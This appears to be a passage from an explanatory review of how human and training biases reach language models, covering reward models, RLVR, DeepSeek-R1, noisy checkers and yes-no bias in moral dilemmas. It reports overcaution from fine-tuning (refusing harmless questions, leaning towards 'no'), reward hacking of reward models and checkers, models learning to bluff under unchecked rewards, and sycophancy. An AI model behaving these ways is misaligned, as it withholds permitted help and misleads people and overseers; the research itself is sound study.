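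Later data suggest that people's preference for confident answers depends on the setting. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) searched seven preference datasets for features that predict which answer wins, controlling for length. In Anthropic's data, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 percentage points. In the Reddit data, giving a definitive, unqualified answer raised that chance by 8 points. But in PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and contentious topics, asserting a definitive opinion lowered it by 8 points. The researchers had removed questions with objectively correct answers, so these results describe preferences in advice and discussion and don't show whether people reward confident mistakes in a proof.

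**Length** also influences preference judgements, and this bias may come more from the reward model than from the annotators. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length, lists or jargon, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. They mainly tested four reward models, and people judged 100 of the pairs for each feature. The models scored padded answers higher in 60.1% of cases and answers with lists higher in 89.5%. People liked lists about as much, but overall the models' choices conflicted with the majority of human judges 39.4% of the time. Across five features, the average correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward model.

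The reward models' training data may explain part of the difference. In a sample of 2,500 examples, when only one of two answers contained jargon, annotators chose that answer 54.4% of the time. This preference is weak, and jargon may simply have appeared more often in the better answers. But a reward model can learn to treat jargon itself as a sign of quality, an error the annotators never made.

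These studies show that preference data reward things other than correctness, but none of them measured how often annotators commit classic fallacies, such as the conjunction fallacy or base-rate neglect, when comparing answers. The closest evidence is still Tversky and Kahneman's experiment in which most students preferred the bad argument about Linda.

### Giving less weight to judgements that look biased

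Horter and colleagues propose to keep the annotators but stop treating every judgement as equally reliable. A language model reads the question, the two answers and the annotator's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The training then uses a separate β for each judgement:

β = logistic(k × (θ − D)).

The threshold θ (theta) is the value of D at which β falls to a half, and k sets how steeply β falls. In the main experiment, θ was 0.40 and k was 30. With these values, β works almost like an on–off switch, falling from 0.89 for a judgement with a D of 0.33 to 0.11 for one with a D of 0.47.

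In the Linda example, suppose the three wrong judgements get a β of 0.1 and the right one gets 0.9. Let g be the right answer's lead, r(right) − r(wrong). The total loss is

−3 × log logistic(−0.1 × g) − log logistic(0.9 × g),

and it is lowest where the pull of the three wrong judgements balances the pull of the right one:

0.3 × logistic(0.1 × g) = 0.9 × logistic(−0.9 × g).

This happens when g is about 1.7, so the right answer now scores about 1.7 higher instead of 1.10 lower, even though three judgements out of four favoured the wrong one. When the scores start out equal, each judgement affects them in proportion to its β, so a single right judgement outweighs three wrong ones whenever its β is more than three times theirs. β now depends on which answer the annotator chose, so it no longer describes how reliable a person is and is only a weight on the evidence.

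The weight given to a judgement has to depend on the annotator's choice as well as on the question. Someone with statistical training may get the Linda problem right, and discounting every judgement about Linda would discount the correct ones too. When Horter and colleagues based β only on whether the question invites bias, the model did no better than with ordinary training.

They tested the method on two sets of questions designed to provoke biases. BRU has 205 questions covering eight biases, including the conjunction fallacy and the gambler's fallacy. CogBias is the collection of 30,000 test cases by Malberg and colleagues, from which the researchers left out stereotyping because it is a social bias. They reduced each question to two options, one correct and one biased. They simulated the annotators' votes, normally giving each question three votes for the biased option and one for the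 correct option. They trained a reward model on these votes and then used it to train Mistral 7B, a small language model.

The table shows how often the model chose the correct option on new CogBias questions. Before any of this training, it did so 42.4% of the time.

| Biased votes per correct vote | Correct with β fixed at 1 (%) | Correct with adjusted β (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9 | 82.7 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 67.6 |
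| 5 | 1.8 | 53.5 |

The middle row shows the amplification that the formulas predict. A quarter of the votes were correct, but the model trained on them with a fixed β was right less than 2% of the time. Other fixed values of β and random ones did no better, as you would expect if the majority always wins. Adjusting β for each judgement prevented the collapse and barely changed the model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

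The average was 67.6%, but the results for individual types of bias were nearly all-or-nothing. For the 21 types that the detector recognised with more than 85% accuracy, the adjusted model beat the ordinary one by more than 80 percentage points. For the four types on which the detector was close to guessing, the gain was one point or less. On BRU, the adjusted model was right 49.2% of the time, against about 10% with a fixed β. That is a large improvement over a badly misled model, but random guessing between two options would do as well, and the test had only 21 questions.

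Horter and colleagues also argue that the method tolerates a poor detector. They added noise to the detector's estimates until it was right only 57% of the time, and found that on average the weights still helped more when it was right than they hurt when it was wrong. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they recalculated the weights without retraining any model. Weights that lean only slightly in the right direction are not enough when biased votes outnumber correct ones by three to one.

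### Who decides which judgements are biased

The obvious objection is that the detector and the answer key have replaced the annotators. In the first row of the table, there is one biased vote for every correct one, so the votes contain no information about which option is right. The model still reached 82.7%, while the detector's own accuracy on CogBias was 82.2%. Anything the model learned about the right answers during training came from the detector, and in the other two rows it learned this even though the votes favoured the wrong answers.

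Real annotators would usually be more informative than that. They may have knowledge the detector lacks, in which case the detector would only have to reject their occasional mistakes. The method is meant for this situation, but the experiment did not include it.

The answer key also influenced the detector. The researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias in CogBias to find the types that the detector tended to get backwards, and reversed its verdicts on those. They chose θ and k by how well the weights separated correct from biased choices on a validation set. They write that the system learned without privileged information about the bias, but this understates their part in it. A company that used the method on real preference data would first need to decide which choices count as biased, at least for a few hundred examples.

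Most people would accept the answer key for the Linda problem. The key is harder to defend for some of the CogBias questions, where the researchers marked as correct the option that the dataset's metric rated least biased. But Malberg and colleagues designed that metric to compare answers to two versions of a question, and one answer on its own may be reasonable. In questions about the status-quo bias and the endowment effect, for example, the supposedly biased option can simply express a preference for keeping what you have.

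Horter and colleagues acknowledge that it risks paternalism to let a language model overrule what people explicitly said. They reply that they reinterpret judgements only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. They add that mental shortcuts save people effort, whereas a language model doesn't face the same limits on time and resources. A model that inherits the shortcuts would pass them on to users who may accept its answers with little questioning.

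The second part of the reply is persuasive for plain errors, since nobody benefits from a model that commits the gambler's fallacy because its annotators were in a hurry. The first part is less secure. The experiments show that people tend to go wrong on a kind of question, not that a particular annotator did. A doctor who blames chest pain on the asthma in a patient's notes may be anchored on the notes or may have good grounds for ruling out heart failure, and the detector can't distinguish the two from the answer alone. Psychologists also disagree about what some of the experiments show. If Hertwig and Gigerenzer are right about how people understand "probable", a detector that follows the textbook would discount some judgements about Linda that contain no mistake.

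Language models used as judges are also biased. In the experiments by Bharadwaj and colleagues, three commercial models favoured sycophantic answers about 75% to 85% of the time, while people favoured them about half the time. A detector with the same bias could leave sycophantic choices at full weight. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) lists two further biases of such judges, towards their own answers and towards answers in a particular position. Horter and colleagues guarded against position bias in the CogBias experiment by showing each pair in both orders.

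The instructions that designers give a judge also matter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write scoring rules for desirable qualities such as supportiveness, without mentioning agreement. Under the rule for "social harmony", the judge had to avoid contentious corrections even when the user had the facts wrong. The researchers then trained copies of a small Llama model, some with judges following these rules and others with judges following rules that favoured the opposite qualities. The first group wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time and the second 36.9%. The difference is modest, and the researchers had picked 20 qualities likely to produce it. With 20 random qualities, the effect went in both directions. Still, the result shows that a designer who asks for supportiveness can unintentionally get unwarranted agreement.

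Other remedies also require someone to set a standard. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief, just large enough to stop training from making such agreement more common. Their method needs a reliable way to tell which beliefs are false. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the rejected answer had an exaggerated flaw, such as padding or flattery. This reduced the reward models' average conflict with human judges from 39.4% to 32.5%. But conflict over sycophancy rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the reward models had already favoured sycophantic answers less often than people did.

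Atwell and colleagues use the model's own probabilities instead of an answer key. They ask the model how likely a claim is, and how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true or false, then use Bayes' rule to calculate how likely the claim should be given the evidence. They then train the model to prefer the answer closest to that result, whatever the user believes. This reduced both sycophancy and departures from Bayes' rule. But the standard tests only consistency, so a model that starts from a badly mistaken probability can meet it and still be wrong.

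## Training on answers that a program can check

RLVR replaces annotators with a program, which seems like an obvious way to keep human flaws out of training. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) make this case in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, arguing that relying on people's worked reasoning "introduces cognitive biases" and limits a model to what its human examples can teach.

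But people still write the answer key, decide how many points each kind of answer earns, and choose the subjects. Any of these steps can introduce a mistake or a debatable assumption.

### How the loop works

The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness so that the answers differ. A program gives each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the better-than-average answers more probable and the others less probable, and moves on to the next question. A common version of the method, called GRPO, measures how much better or worse than average an answer is by its advantage:

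advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose a model answers Wason's card puzzle 16 times and gives the right answer, "E and 7", four times. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one of the 16 answers is right, its advantage is 3.87, so training reinforces it more strongly.

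Training a model on answers that a program can check makes right answers more probable, along with whatever reasoning the model wrote before them, so the model can pick up habits of reasoning that nobody demonstrated.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, suspected that human patterns of reasoning restrict what a model tries. So they skipped supervised fine-tuning and applied the loop directly to a base model, DeepSeek-V3 Base. They asked it only to reason first and then answer, and rewarded it for right answers and for following that format.

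The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained for 10,400 steps of 512 answers each. During training, its score on a 2024 mathematics competition for American high-school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average competitor's. Taking the most common of several answers to each question raised the score to 86.7%.

The model's answers also grew longer, and it reviewed its own work more often. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a longer version of the paper, words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common during training. People's written solutions often leave out this kind of checking, so a model that only imitates them may not learn it. AI models have since solved open problems that had no human solution to copy, such as the local smoothing conjecture, which OpenAI's models proved in October 2026.

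R1-Zero shows that a model can learn to reason well without imitating human solutions, but it is weaker evidence that imitating them holds a model back. DeepSeek's next model, R1, started with supervised fine-tuning on examples that people had helped to write. After that step it scored only 59.0% on the same competition, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the small number of examples. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 74.0%, and the finished model scored 79.8%, slightly more than R1-Zero. Guo and colleagues did not measure cognitive biases in either model, so their remark about biases is a reason for the experiment, not a finding.

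R1-Zero had also been exposed to human reasoning, because its base model was pretrained on web pages and e-books that included a great deal of mathematics and code. Some of the web pages contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the model's ability to generate plausible attempts, which reinforcement learning could then select from, to this pretraining.

Researchers disagree about how much this training adds to what a base model can already do. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews both sides. When a base model gets as many attempts at each question as the trained one, the gap between them often shrinks, which suggests that training mostly makes the model more reliable at finding solutions it could already produce. But some longer training runs have reached solutions that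 repeated sampling from the base model did not. If training mostly improves reliability, the checker is selecting among ways of reasoning that the model learned from people's writing, and a bad habit from that writing disappears only if it leads to wrong final answers on the training questions.

### What people added to R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese mid-solution. To fix this, DeepSeek collected thousands of R1-Zero's solutions with correct final answers. Annotators rewrote some of them in a more natural, conversational style. A language model then rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. DeepSeek began R1's training with these examples.

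The annotators were changing how the reasoning sounded, and the designers wanted it written in the first person because users find that more engaging. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, while R1 more often writes "I". *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and attributes the vivid reasoning mainly to DeepSeek's engineering rather than to human-like intelligence.

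DeepSeek also added a reward for keeping to one language, equal to the share of words in the right language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward stopped the model from mixing languages and left its mathematics scores about the same, but slightly lowered its coding scores. Giving up a little accuracy for readability is sensible, but that preference came from the designers. A reward based only on correct answers would have favoured mixing languages.

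For tasks such as writing, where no program can check the result, DeepSeek also used reward models to train R1. It used the reward model for helpfulness only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because with more steps the language model learned to exploit the reward model's flaws. In one run, the reward kept rising while the language model got worse at programming problems.

### When the checker is wrong

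A checking program can reject right answers or accept wrong ones. Simple programs that compare an answer with a key tend to reject too many answers, for example because the key has 1/2 and the model wrote 0.5. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of mathematics training data in which over 38% of the answers that such a program rejected were right. Language models used as checkers tend to accept too many answers. The paper also cites work in which they accepted between 35% and 67% of wrong answers that opened with a phrase like "Let's solve this problem step by step".

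Whether these errors matter depends on a comparison that Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out for GRPO. Let

J = (share of right answers accepted) − (share of wrong answers accepted).

If a checker accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, J is 0.7. A right answer then earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.2. Training favours answers that earn more than the average, so right answers still gain ground. If *p* is the model's probability of answering wrongly, it changes at the rate

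−η × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²,

where η is the size of the training steps and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything here except J is positive. If J is above zero, *p* therefore falls towards zero, and errors in checking only slow the process down. With J at 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps. If J is zero, the rewards carry no information. If J is below zero, the checker rewards wrong answers more often than right ones, and training makes the model worse until it is always wrong.

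Rad and colleagues tested this by training a small model on 10,239 Python problems and randomly reversing some of the checker's verdicts. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems. The table shows its score after 1,410 training steps, averaged over five runs.

| Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | J | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8 |
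| 90 | 20 | 0.7 | 18.6 |
| 30 | 0 | 0.3 | 16.0 |
| 100 | 70 | 0.3 | 14.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.0 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 60 | −0.1 | 0.2 |

The model improved even when the checker rejected 70% of right answers, but it collapsed when wrong answers had a slight advantage. The two rows where J is 0.3 suggest that accepting wrong answers does more harm than rejecting right ones.

The experiment is stronger evidence for the reversal than for the claim that errors only slow training. The runs stopped while the models trained with noisy checkers were still behind, so it is unknown whether they would have caught up. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, notes that random errors also lower the final score when training has a fixed budget and a penalty for moving far from the starting model, as it often does.

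A more serious limitation is that the errors were random, whereas a person who believes in "E and 4" makes the same mistake consistently. If this person writes a key for 1,000 questions, 20 of which are versions of the card puzzle, and gets everything else right, the key is 98% accurate and J looks excellent overall. But on the 20 card puzzles, training always rewards "E and 4" and never "E and 7", which pushes the model towards the human mistake. If the same person also wrote the key for the test questions, the model's score will go up as it learns the error.

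*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports controlled experiments with checkers that consistently misjudge answers with a certain property. Depending on the type of error, training was slower, plateaued or collapsed. The outcome seems to depend mostly on whether the model can exploit the error. In the studies that *Checking the Checkers* reviews, training stalled or collapsed when a model could produce the wrong answers that the checker accepted, while consistent errors that a model could not trigger did gradual or limited damage. A checker's overall accuracy is therefore only a rough guide to how well it will train a model. In one case, a far more accurate checker improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.

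*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) also gives direct evidence that annotators' mistakes affect the trained model. Zhu and Kang re-examined studies in which models had apparently learned well from wrong answer keys, and found that the keys contained right answers. Models trained on keys that really were wrong did 8–10% worse on mathematics than models trained on clean data. In translating questions into database queries, real mistakes by human annotators lowered accuracy by 5–12%. The improved training algorithms they tried did no better than basic GRPO. A biased answer key would reach the model in the same way, though these mistakes are not necessarily cognitive biases.

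If designers know how often the checker errs, they can adjust the rewards. Let *f* be the share of wrong answers it accepts and *m* the share of right answers it rejects. Cai and colleagues replace the reward with

corrected reward = (reward − f) / (1 − f − m),

which requires *f* and *m* to add up to less than 1. This is the same condition as J being above zero. If *f* is 0.1 and *m* is 0.3, an accepted answer gets 1.5 and a rejected one −0.17. A right answer then earns 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17, or 1 on average, and a wrong answer earns 0, just as they would with a perfect checker.

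This correction works well for random errors but would not help with the card puzzles. With *f* and *m* both at about 0.02, the reward for "E and 4" would change from 1 to 1.02. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their formula assumes the same error rates for all answers. They also need another judge to estimate the rates, and they use a small language model to recheck some of the rejected answers.

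### The price of a wrong guess

Even with a perfect answer key, designers have to decide how to score "I don't know". The usual rule gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. In training, "I don't know" gets the same advantage as a wrong answer, so every lucky guess in a group makes the model less likely to say "I don't know". R1's training included 22,000 science questions with four to eight options each, on which a blind guess is right 12.5% to 25% of the time.

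A penalty *c* for wrong answers changes this. A guess that is right with probability *q* earns

q − c × (1 − q)

on average, which is above zero only if *q* is greater than c / (1 + c). With a penalty of 0.25, guessing pays above 20%. With a penalty of 1 it pays above 50%, and with a penalty of 4 it pays above 80%. No program can work out the right penalty, because it depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. A low penalty might suit a pub quiz, while a question about the dose of a medicine calls for a high one. A model that uses the same threshold for both has taken it from whoever set the score.

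Models seem to abstain less after training for reasoning. Tu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model, left 480 factual questions unanswered, while R1 left 81. R1 was also more accurate on the questions both attempted (34.6% against 27.5%), and its confidence matched its accuracy better. It did only moderately well on the questions V3 had declined to answer.

The scoring rule may not be the whole explanation. After supervised fine-tuning on R1's answers, with no reinforcement learning, a 32B version of Qwen 2.5 left 76 questions unanswered, down from 2,492. Its accuracy on shared questions barely changed, and its confidence became less reliable. The model could have learned from R1's examples to always answer, but Tu and colleagues note that other kinds of reasoning training have similar effects.

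Designers can reward a model for saying "I don't know" instead of penalising wrong answers. If "I don't know" scores *b*, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, guessing has the higher expected score only when *q*, the chance of being right, is above *b*. This is equivalent to a penalty of *c* for wrong answers when *b* = *c* / (1 + *c*). Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied what happens when a model is rewarded for an answer that nobody checks, as "I don't know" is here.

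In one of their examples, a model has to say whether a Python function is correct. It can answer "buggy" and give an input that makes the function fail, which a program can confirm by running it. Tests cannot prove that a function is correct, so the reward pays *b* for every answer of "correct". If the function has a bug, that answer is a bluff that always pays. The honest answer pays *r*, but only if the model finds a failing input, which it does with probability *p*. Honesty should therefore survive if

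p × r / b > 1.

One of their code models started with a *p* of 0.735. If a confirmed bug earns 1, bluffing earns this model more whenever *b* is above 0.735.

The rule held up well in seven set-ups, which also included logic puzzles and school mathematics. No run with a ratio above 1 ended with the model bluffing almost all the time. Most runs with a ratio well below 1 did, but some just below 1 recovered because the model got better at honest answers before it stopped giving them. To test this explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest answers at random, with a probability equal to the model's initial success rate. On logic puzzles with a ratio of 0.95, all four lottery runs ended with the model bluffing almost all the time, while all four runs with the real checker recovered, and their models gave the honest answer 68% to 85% of the time.

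A larger reward for honesty is not always better. At a ratio of 3, the two code models labelled only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct, and most of the rest as buggy. In the school mathematics set-up, "I don't know" was the unchecked answer. When the model did answer, it was right about 70% of the time, so a reward of more than about 0.7 for "I don't know" could train it to stop attempting problems it could solve.

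### Which subjects get checked

Automatic checking also favours questions with a single answer that a program can recognise. R1's reasoning questions covered mathematics, programming, science and logic. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness was hard to determine. The logic questions included brain teasers and some probability problems, so R1 may have practised on puzzles like those in the 2024 study. But such training gives a model little practice with choices between risks or with questions whose framing might sway it. Designers could write answer keys for these too, but they would have to decide which attitude to risk counts as correct.

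A model that learns to check its work in mathematics might also catch its biases elsewhere. Psychologists often attribute people's biases to quick, intuitive judgement that careful thought can override. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) tested whether longer reasoning also reduces bias in language models. He used 30 management scenarios from Malberg and colleagues' collection, five for each of six biases, and compared answers with and without the biasing detail. Seven models from four families answered every version ten times. Where a model allowed it, he varied how much it could reason before answering and recorded how much it actually did.

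Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce any model's bias. A bias score of 0 means that the detail made no difference, and 1 means that it moved the answer from one end of the answer scale to the other. Models that reasoned first scored 0.03 higher on average than the versions that did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Comparing R1 with DeepSeek-V3 comes closest to testing DeepSeek's remark about cognitive biases, because both models come from the same base. R1 scored 0.275 and V3 scored 0.249, again too small a difference to mean much. R1 had also trained on examples that people rewrote, and Kraishan did not test R1-Zero. He mentions an earlier study in which R1 and another reasoning model resisted framing better than other models but were no better at resisting other biases.

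The results apply only to fairly short reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 gives the cleanest comparison because it is the same model with reasoning switched on or off, but it averaged 620 tokens at the highest setting. GPT-5.1 used about 118 tokens regardless of the limit Kraishan set. No model averaged more than about 3,400 tokens on any scenario, while R1-Zero's training allowed answers of up to 65,536 tokens.

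The biases also differed in direction. Only anchoring clearly worked as it does in people. An irrelevant number shifted the answer towards it by 0.16 on average, or about a step and a half on a scale from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The framing effect was reliably reversed, so the wording influenced the models in the opposite direction from people.

Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, was also reversed in all seven models, although results varied too much across the five scenarios to give a reliable estimate of the effect's size. Kraishan points out that someone who cared only about the average payoff would choose this way, and suggests that training models to give "rational" answers may have taught them that standard. If so, the models have learned a particular attitude to risk, which expected utility theory permits but does not require.

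Kraishan also tried a simpler method, telling the models to restate every number in the question before answering. This reduced anchoring slightly more than extra reasoning did. Anchoring fell in all five scenarios, but the average drop was only 0.015 and, with so few scenarios, was not quite statistically significant.

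## Errors that corrective training adds or hides

Fine-tuning can also give a model errors that its annotators do not make, such as refusing harmless questions. It can hide an error if the model learns to give the right answer only in the situations that training covered.

### Four studies of moral dilemmas

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports the best-known example of an added error. The study compared chat models' decisions and advice in realistic dilemmas with people's answers to the same dilemmas.

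In the first study, 285 people from a representative US sample and four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) responded to 22 dilemmas. Nine set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought. The other 13 mostly set the greater good against a moral rule, and one of them was about assisted suicide. The models gave more altruistic answers than people did to the first nine dilemmas, and favoured inaction more than people did in the other 13.

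People also favour inaction, a tendency psychologists call **omission bias**. People judge the same harm more harshly when they cause it by acting than when they allow it. This bias may also explain some of the models' altruism. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it required none, as when someone stays in a job they hate because it helps others.

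In the second study, with 474 new participants, Cheung and colleagues reworded the dilemmas so that the same choice sometimes required a "yes" and sometimes a "no". The omission bias appeared again, and most of the models also showed a new bias towards answering "no", so their advice could reverse depending on the wording. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, names GPT-4o as the exception.

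The third study, with 491 people, used everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. Changing which answer meant "yes" shifted people's choices by 4.6 percentage points on average and the four models' choices by 9.8 to 33.7 points. With a 20-point shift, a model might recommend helping a friend 40% of the time when "yes" means helping and 60% of the time when "no" means helping.

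The two biases are easy to confuse because "no" often means doing nothing. In the first two questions in the table, you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. In the last two, the call has not started and you are already sitting with your roommate, so doing nothing means helping.

| Question | Always helps | Always avoids acting | Always says "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you leave the call to help? | Yes (helps) | No (stays on the call) | No (stays on the call) |
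| Do you stay on the call rather than help? | No (helps) | Yes (stays on the call) | No (helps) |
| Do you go to the call? | No (helps) | No (helps) | No (helps) |
| Do you stay with your roommate rather than go? | Yes (helps) | Yes (helps) | No (goes to the call) |

Always saying "no" is an error by any standard of consistency. The first two questions offer the same two actions, so a model that says "no" to both has advised the user both to stay on the call and to leave it. Avoiding action is more defensible, since a person can consistently believe that causing harm is worse than allowing it.

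People answering surveys tend to agree with whatever the question states. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites earlier research that puts this effect at around 10%. The models lean towards "no", so this is also not a habit they have copied from people.

### Whether fine-tuning is to blame

In the fourth study, Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of the biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the chat version, and Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that only the chat version showed strong omission and yes–no biases. Cheung and colleagues conclude that the biases probably come from fine-tuning models as chatbots. Maier told Dolan that the cause was aligning the model with what the company and its users considered good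 behaviour.

This is the right kind of comparison because all three versions share the same pretraining. But the base model may have shown no bias only because it could not do the task, as seems to have happened when Gupta and colleagues tested the same base model in chat format.

Centaur is partial evidence against this objection. It was also fine-tuned, so fine-tuning alone is not enough to produce the biases, and the content of the training must matter. But Centaur was trained on people's answers, and people have little yes–no bias, so its training could have removed a tendency that the base model already had.

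The comparison also can't show which part of chatbot training is responsible. Maier points to the common practice of training on people's ratings of answers, but chatbot training usually includes worked answers too. If ratings are the cause, the annotators did not pass on a habit of their own. They may have rewarded caution, which became a general lean towards "no", but the study did not test this.

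In another study, instruction tuning reduced bias on average. In *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2025) tested eight base models and their instruction-tuned versions on factual questions, such as whether an iguana basks in the sun. The right answer was "yes" half the time, so they measured bias as the share of "yes" answers minus the share of "no" answers. A model that says "yes" to 60% of the questions scores 0.2. The tuned versions were less biased by an average of 0.04 to 0.17, depending on the questions and the prompt. The direction of the bias also varied, and some model families switched from favoring "yes" to favoring "no" when the questions changed.

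Fine-tuning therefore doesn't always create a yes–no bias. The fourth study is reasonable evidence that it created such a bias, or revealed an existing one, in one model's answers to moral dilemmas.

### How much depends on the format

Small changes in format can alter what a model seems to value. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) repeated Takemoto's experiment in which models decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. With the options labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2", they reproduced his results for the small chat version of Llama 2, including preferences for sparing passengers and the elderly. When they relabelled the options "(A)" and "(B)", almost all of the model's apparent preferences reversed.

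The model's preference about the elderly only appeared to change, because with the new labels it almost always chose (B) or gave no valid answer. The program that generated the scenarios had also put some characteristics under one label more often than the other, so a model that kept choosing one label would appear to prefer those characteristics.

This does not refute Cheung and colleagues, because Oh and Demberg did not retest the same dilemmas and the yes–no bias is itself an effect of wording. But the bias is hard to interpret, since a model that answers "no" to both questions about the roommate may favour the word "no", the option printed last, or rejecting whatever is proposed.

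Braun gave five chat models 3,394 English questions about legal texts in several wordings. When GPT-4o chose between two labels, such as "valid" and "void", it picked the second label 1,265 times. When it was asked a yes-or-no question instead, such as "Is this clause valid?", it gave the equivalent answer, "no", 2,145 times. Braun concludes that the models favour the word "no" regardless of its meaning.

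Braun's counts better fit a different explanation, that asking models about a statement makes them more likely to reject it. All five models rejected the statement that a clause was valid more often in both wordings than when they chose between the labels "valid" and "void", even though rejecting it took a "no" in one wording and a "yes" in the other. GPT-4o answered "yes" 1,918 times to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", where "yes" meant "void". Braun compared the number of "no" answers to this question with the number of times the models had picked "void", but a "no" here meant "valid". He found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

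Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated the possible causes in ten newer models, using 20 dilemmas largely from Cheung and colleagues' materials. Huang asked the models whether they approved of a course of action and, in a separate conversation, whether they opposed it. Huang also reversed the order of "yes" and "no", and replaced the words with neutral labels.

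Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest bias when it answered without reasoning first. With "yes" printed first, it endorsed a course of action 91 percentage points less often when endorsing it meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". With "no" printed first, the gap was 49 points. The average of the two gaps, 70 points, is the effect of the word, and half their difference, 21 points, is the effect of its position. With neutral labels, the model had no clear tendency to approve or reject, so most of the bias came from a preference for the word "no". Letting the model reason first reduced the 91-point gap by 70 points.

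GPT-5.6 Luna looked almost unbiased on the ordinary test but showed a 42-point preference for approving when the labels were neutral. When Huang used full questions in the style of Cheung and colleagues, this preference fell to between 7 and 13 points, too little to distinguish from zero. A single test can therefore miss a bias or exaggerate it. Huang did not include base models in the main tests, so those tests don't show which of these biases came from fine-tuning.

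The biases were largest when a model rated the two courses of action almost equally, and almost disappeared when it strongly favoured one. This may explain why fine-tuning reduced yes–no bias on Bhatt and Ivanova's factual questions. Unlike dilemmas, those questions have settled answers, and wording has little effect on a model that knows the answer.

Format may also matter less in ordinary conversation. When Huang let the models state their decisions in their own words, 97.5% of the responses made a clear choice, and the choices agreed well with the models' numerical ratings. The yes–no bias is probably a bigger risk for software that asks a model for a one-word answer than for a user who asks for advice.

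Omission bias is hard to measure for a similar reason. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 218 dilemmas, each in two versions. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer, and a friend can end its suffering by killing it. In the first version, the friend waits to be told, and the model is asked whether it would have the friend do it. In the second, the friend will go ahead unless the driver objects, and the model is asked whether it would stop the friend. Answering "no" both times means doing nothing both times, although the deer goes on suffering in the first version and dies in the second.

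The models said "no" to both questions in 6% to 55% of the dilemmas. Lee and colleagues count this as omission bias, but because "no" always meant inaction, a general tendency to say "no" would produce the same answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had the lowest rate of double "no" answers, said "yes" to both questions in 23% of the dilemmas, more than any other model. When Lee and colleagues told the models to state a moral principle before answering, double "no" answers became less common on average, but double "yes" answers became more common.

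### Over-correction and refusals

Training can overshoot in the same way. In the University of Maryland's *To Make Better AI, Stop Tackling Problems ‘Whack-a-Mole’-Style, UMD Researcher Says* (2025), the linguist Philip Resnik warns that fixing biases one at a time may create new ones. In one well-known case, an attempt to reduce bias led an AI system to depict the Founding Fathers of the United States as racially diverse. Showing a mixture of people is a sensible correction for a picture of "a doctor" but a factual error in a picture of particular historical people.

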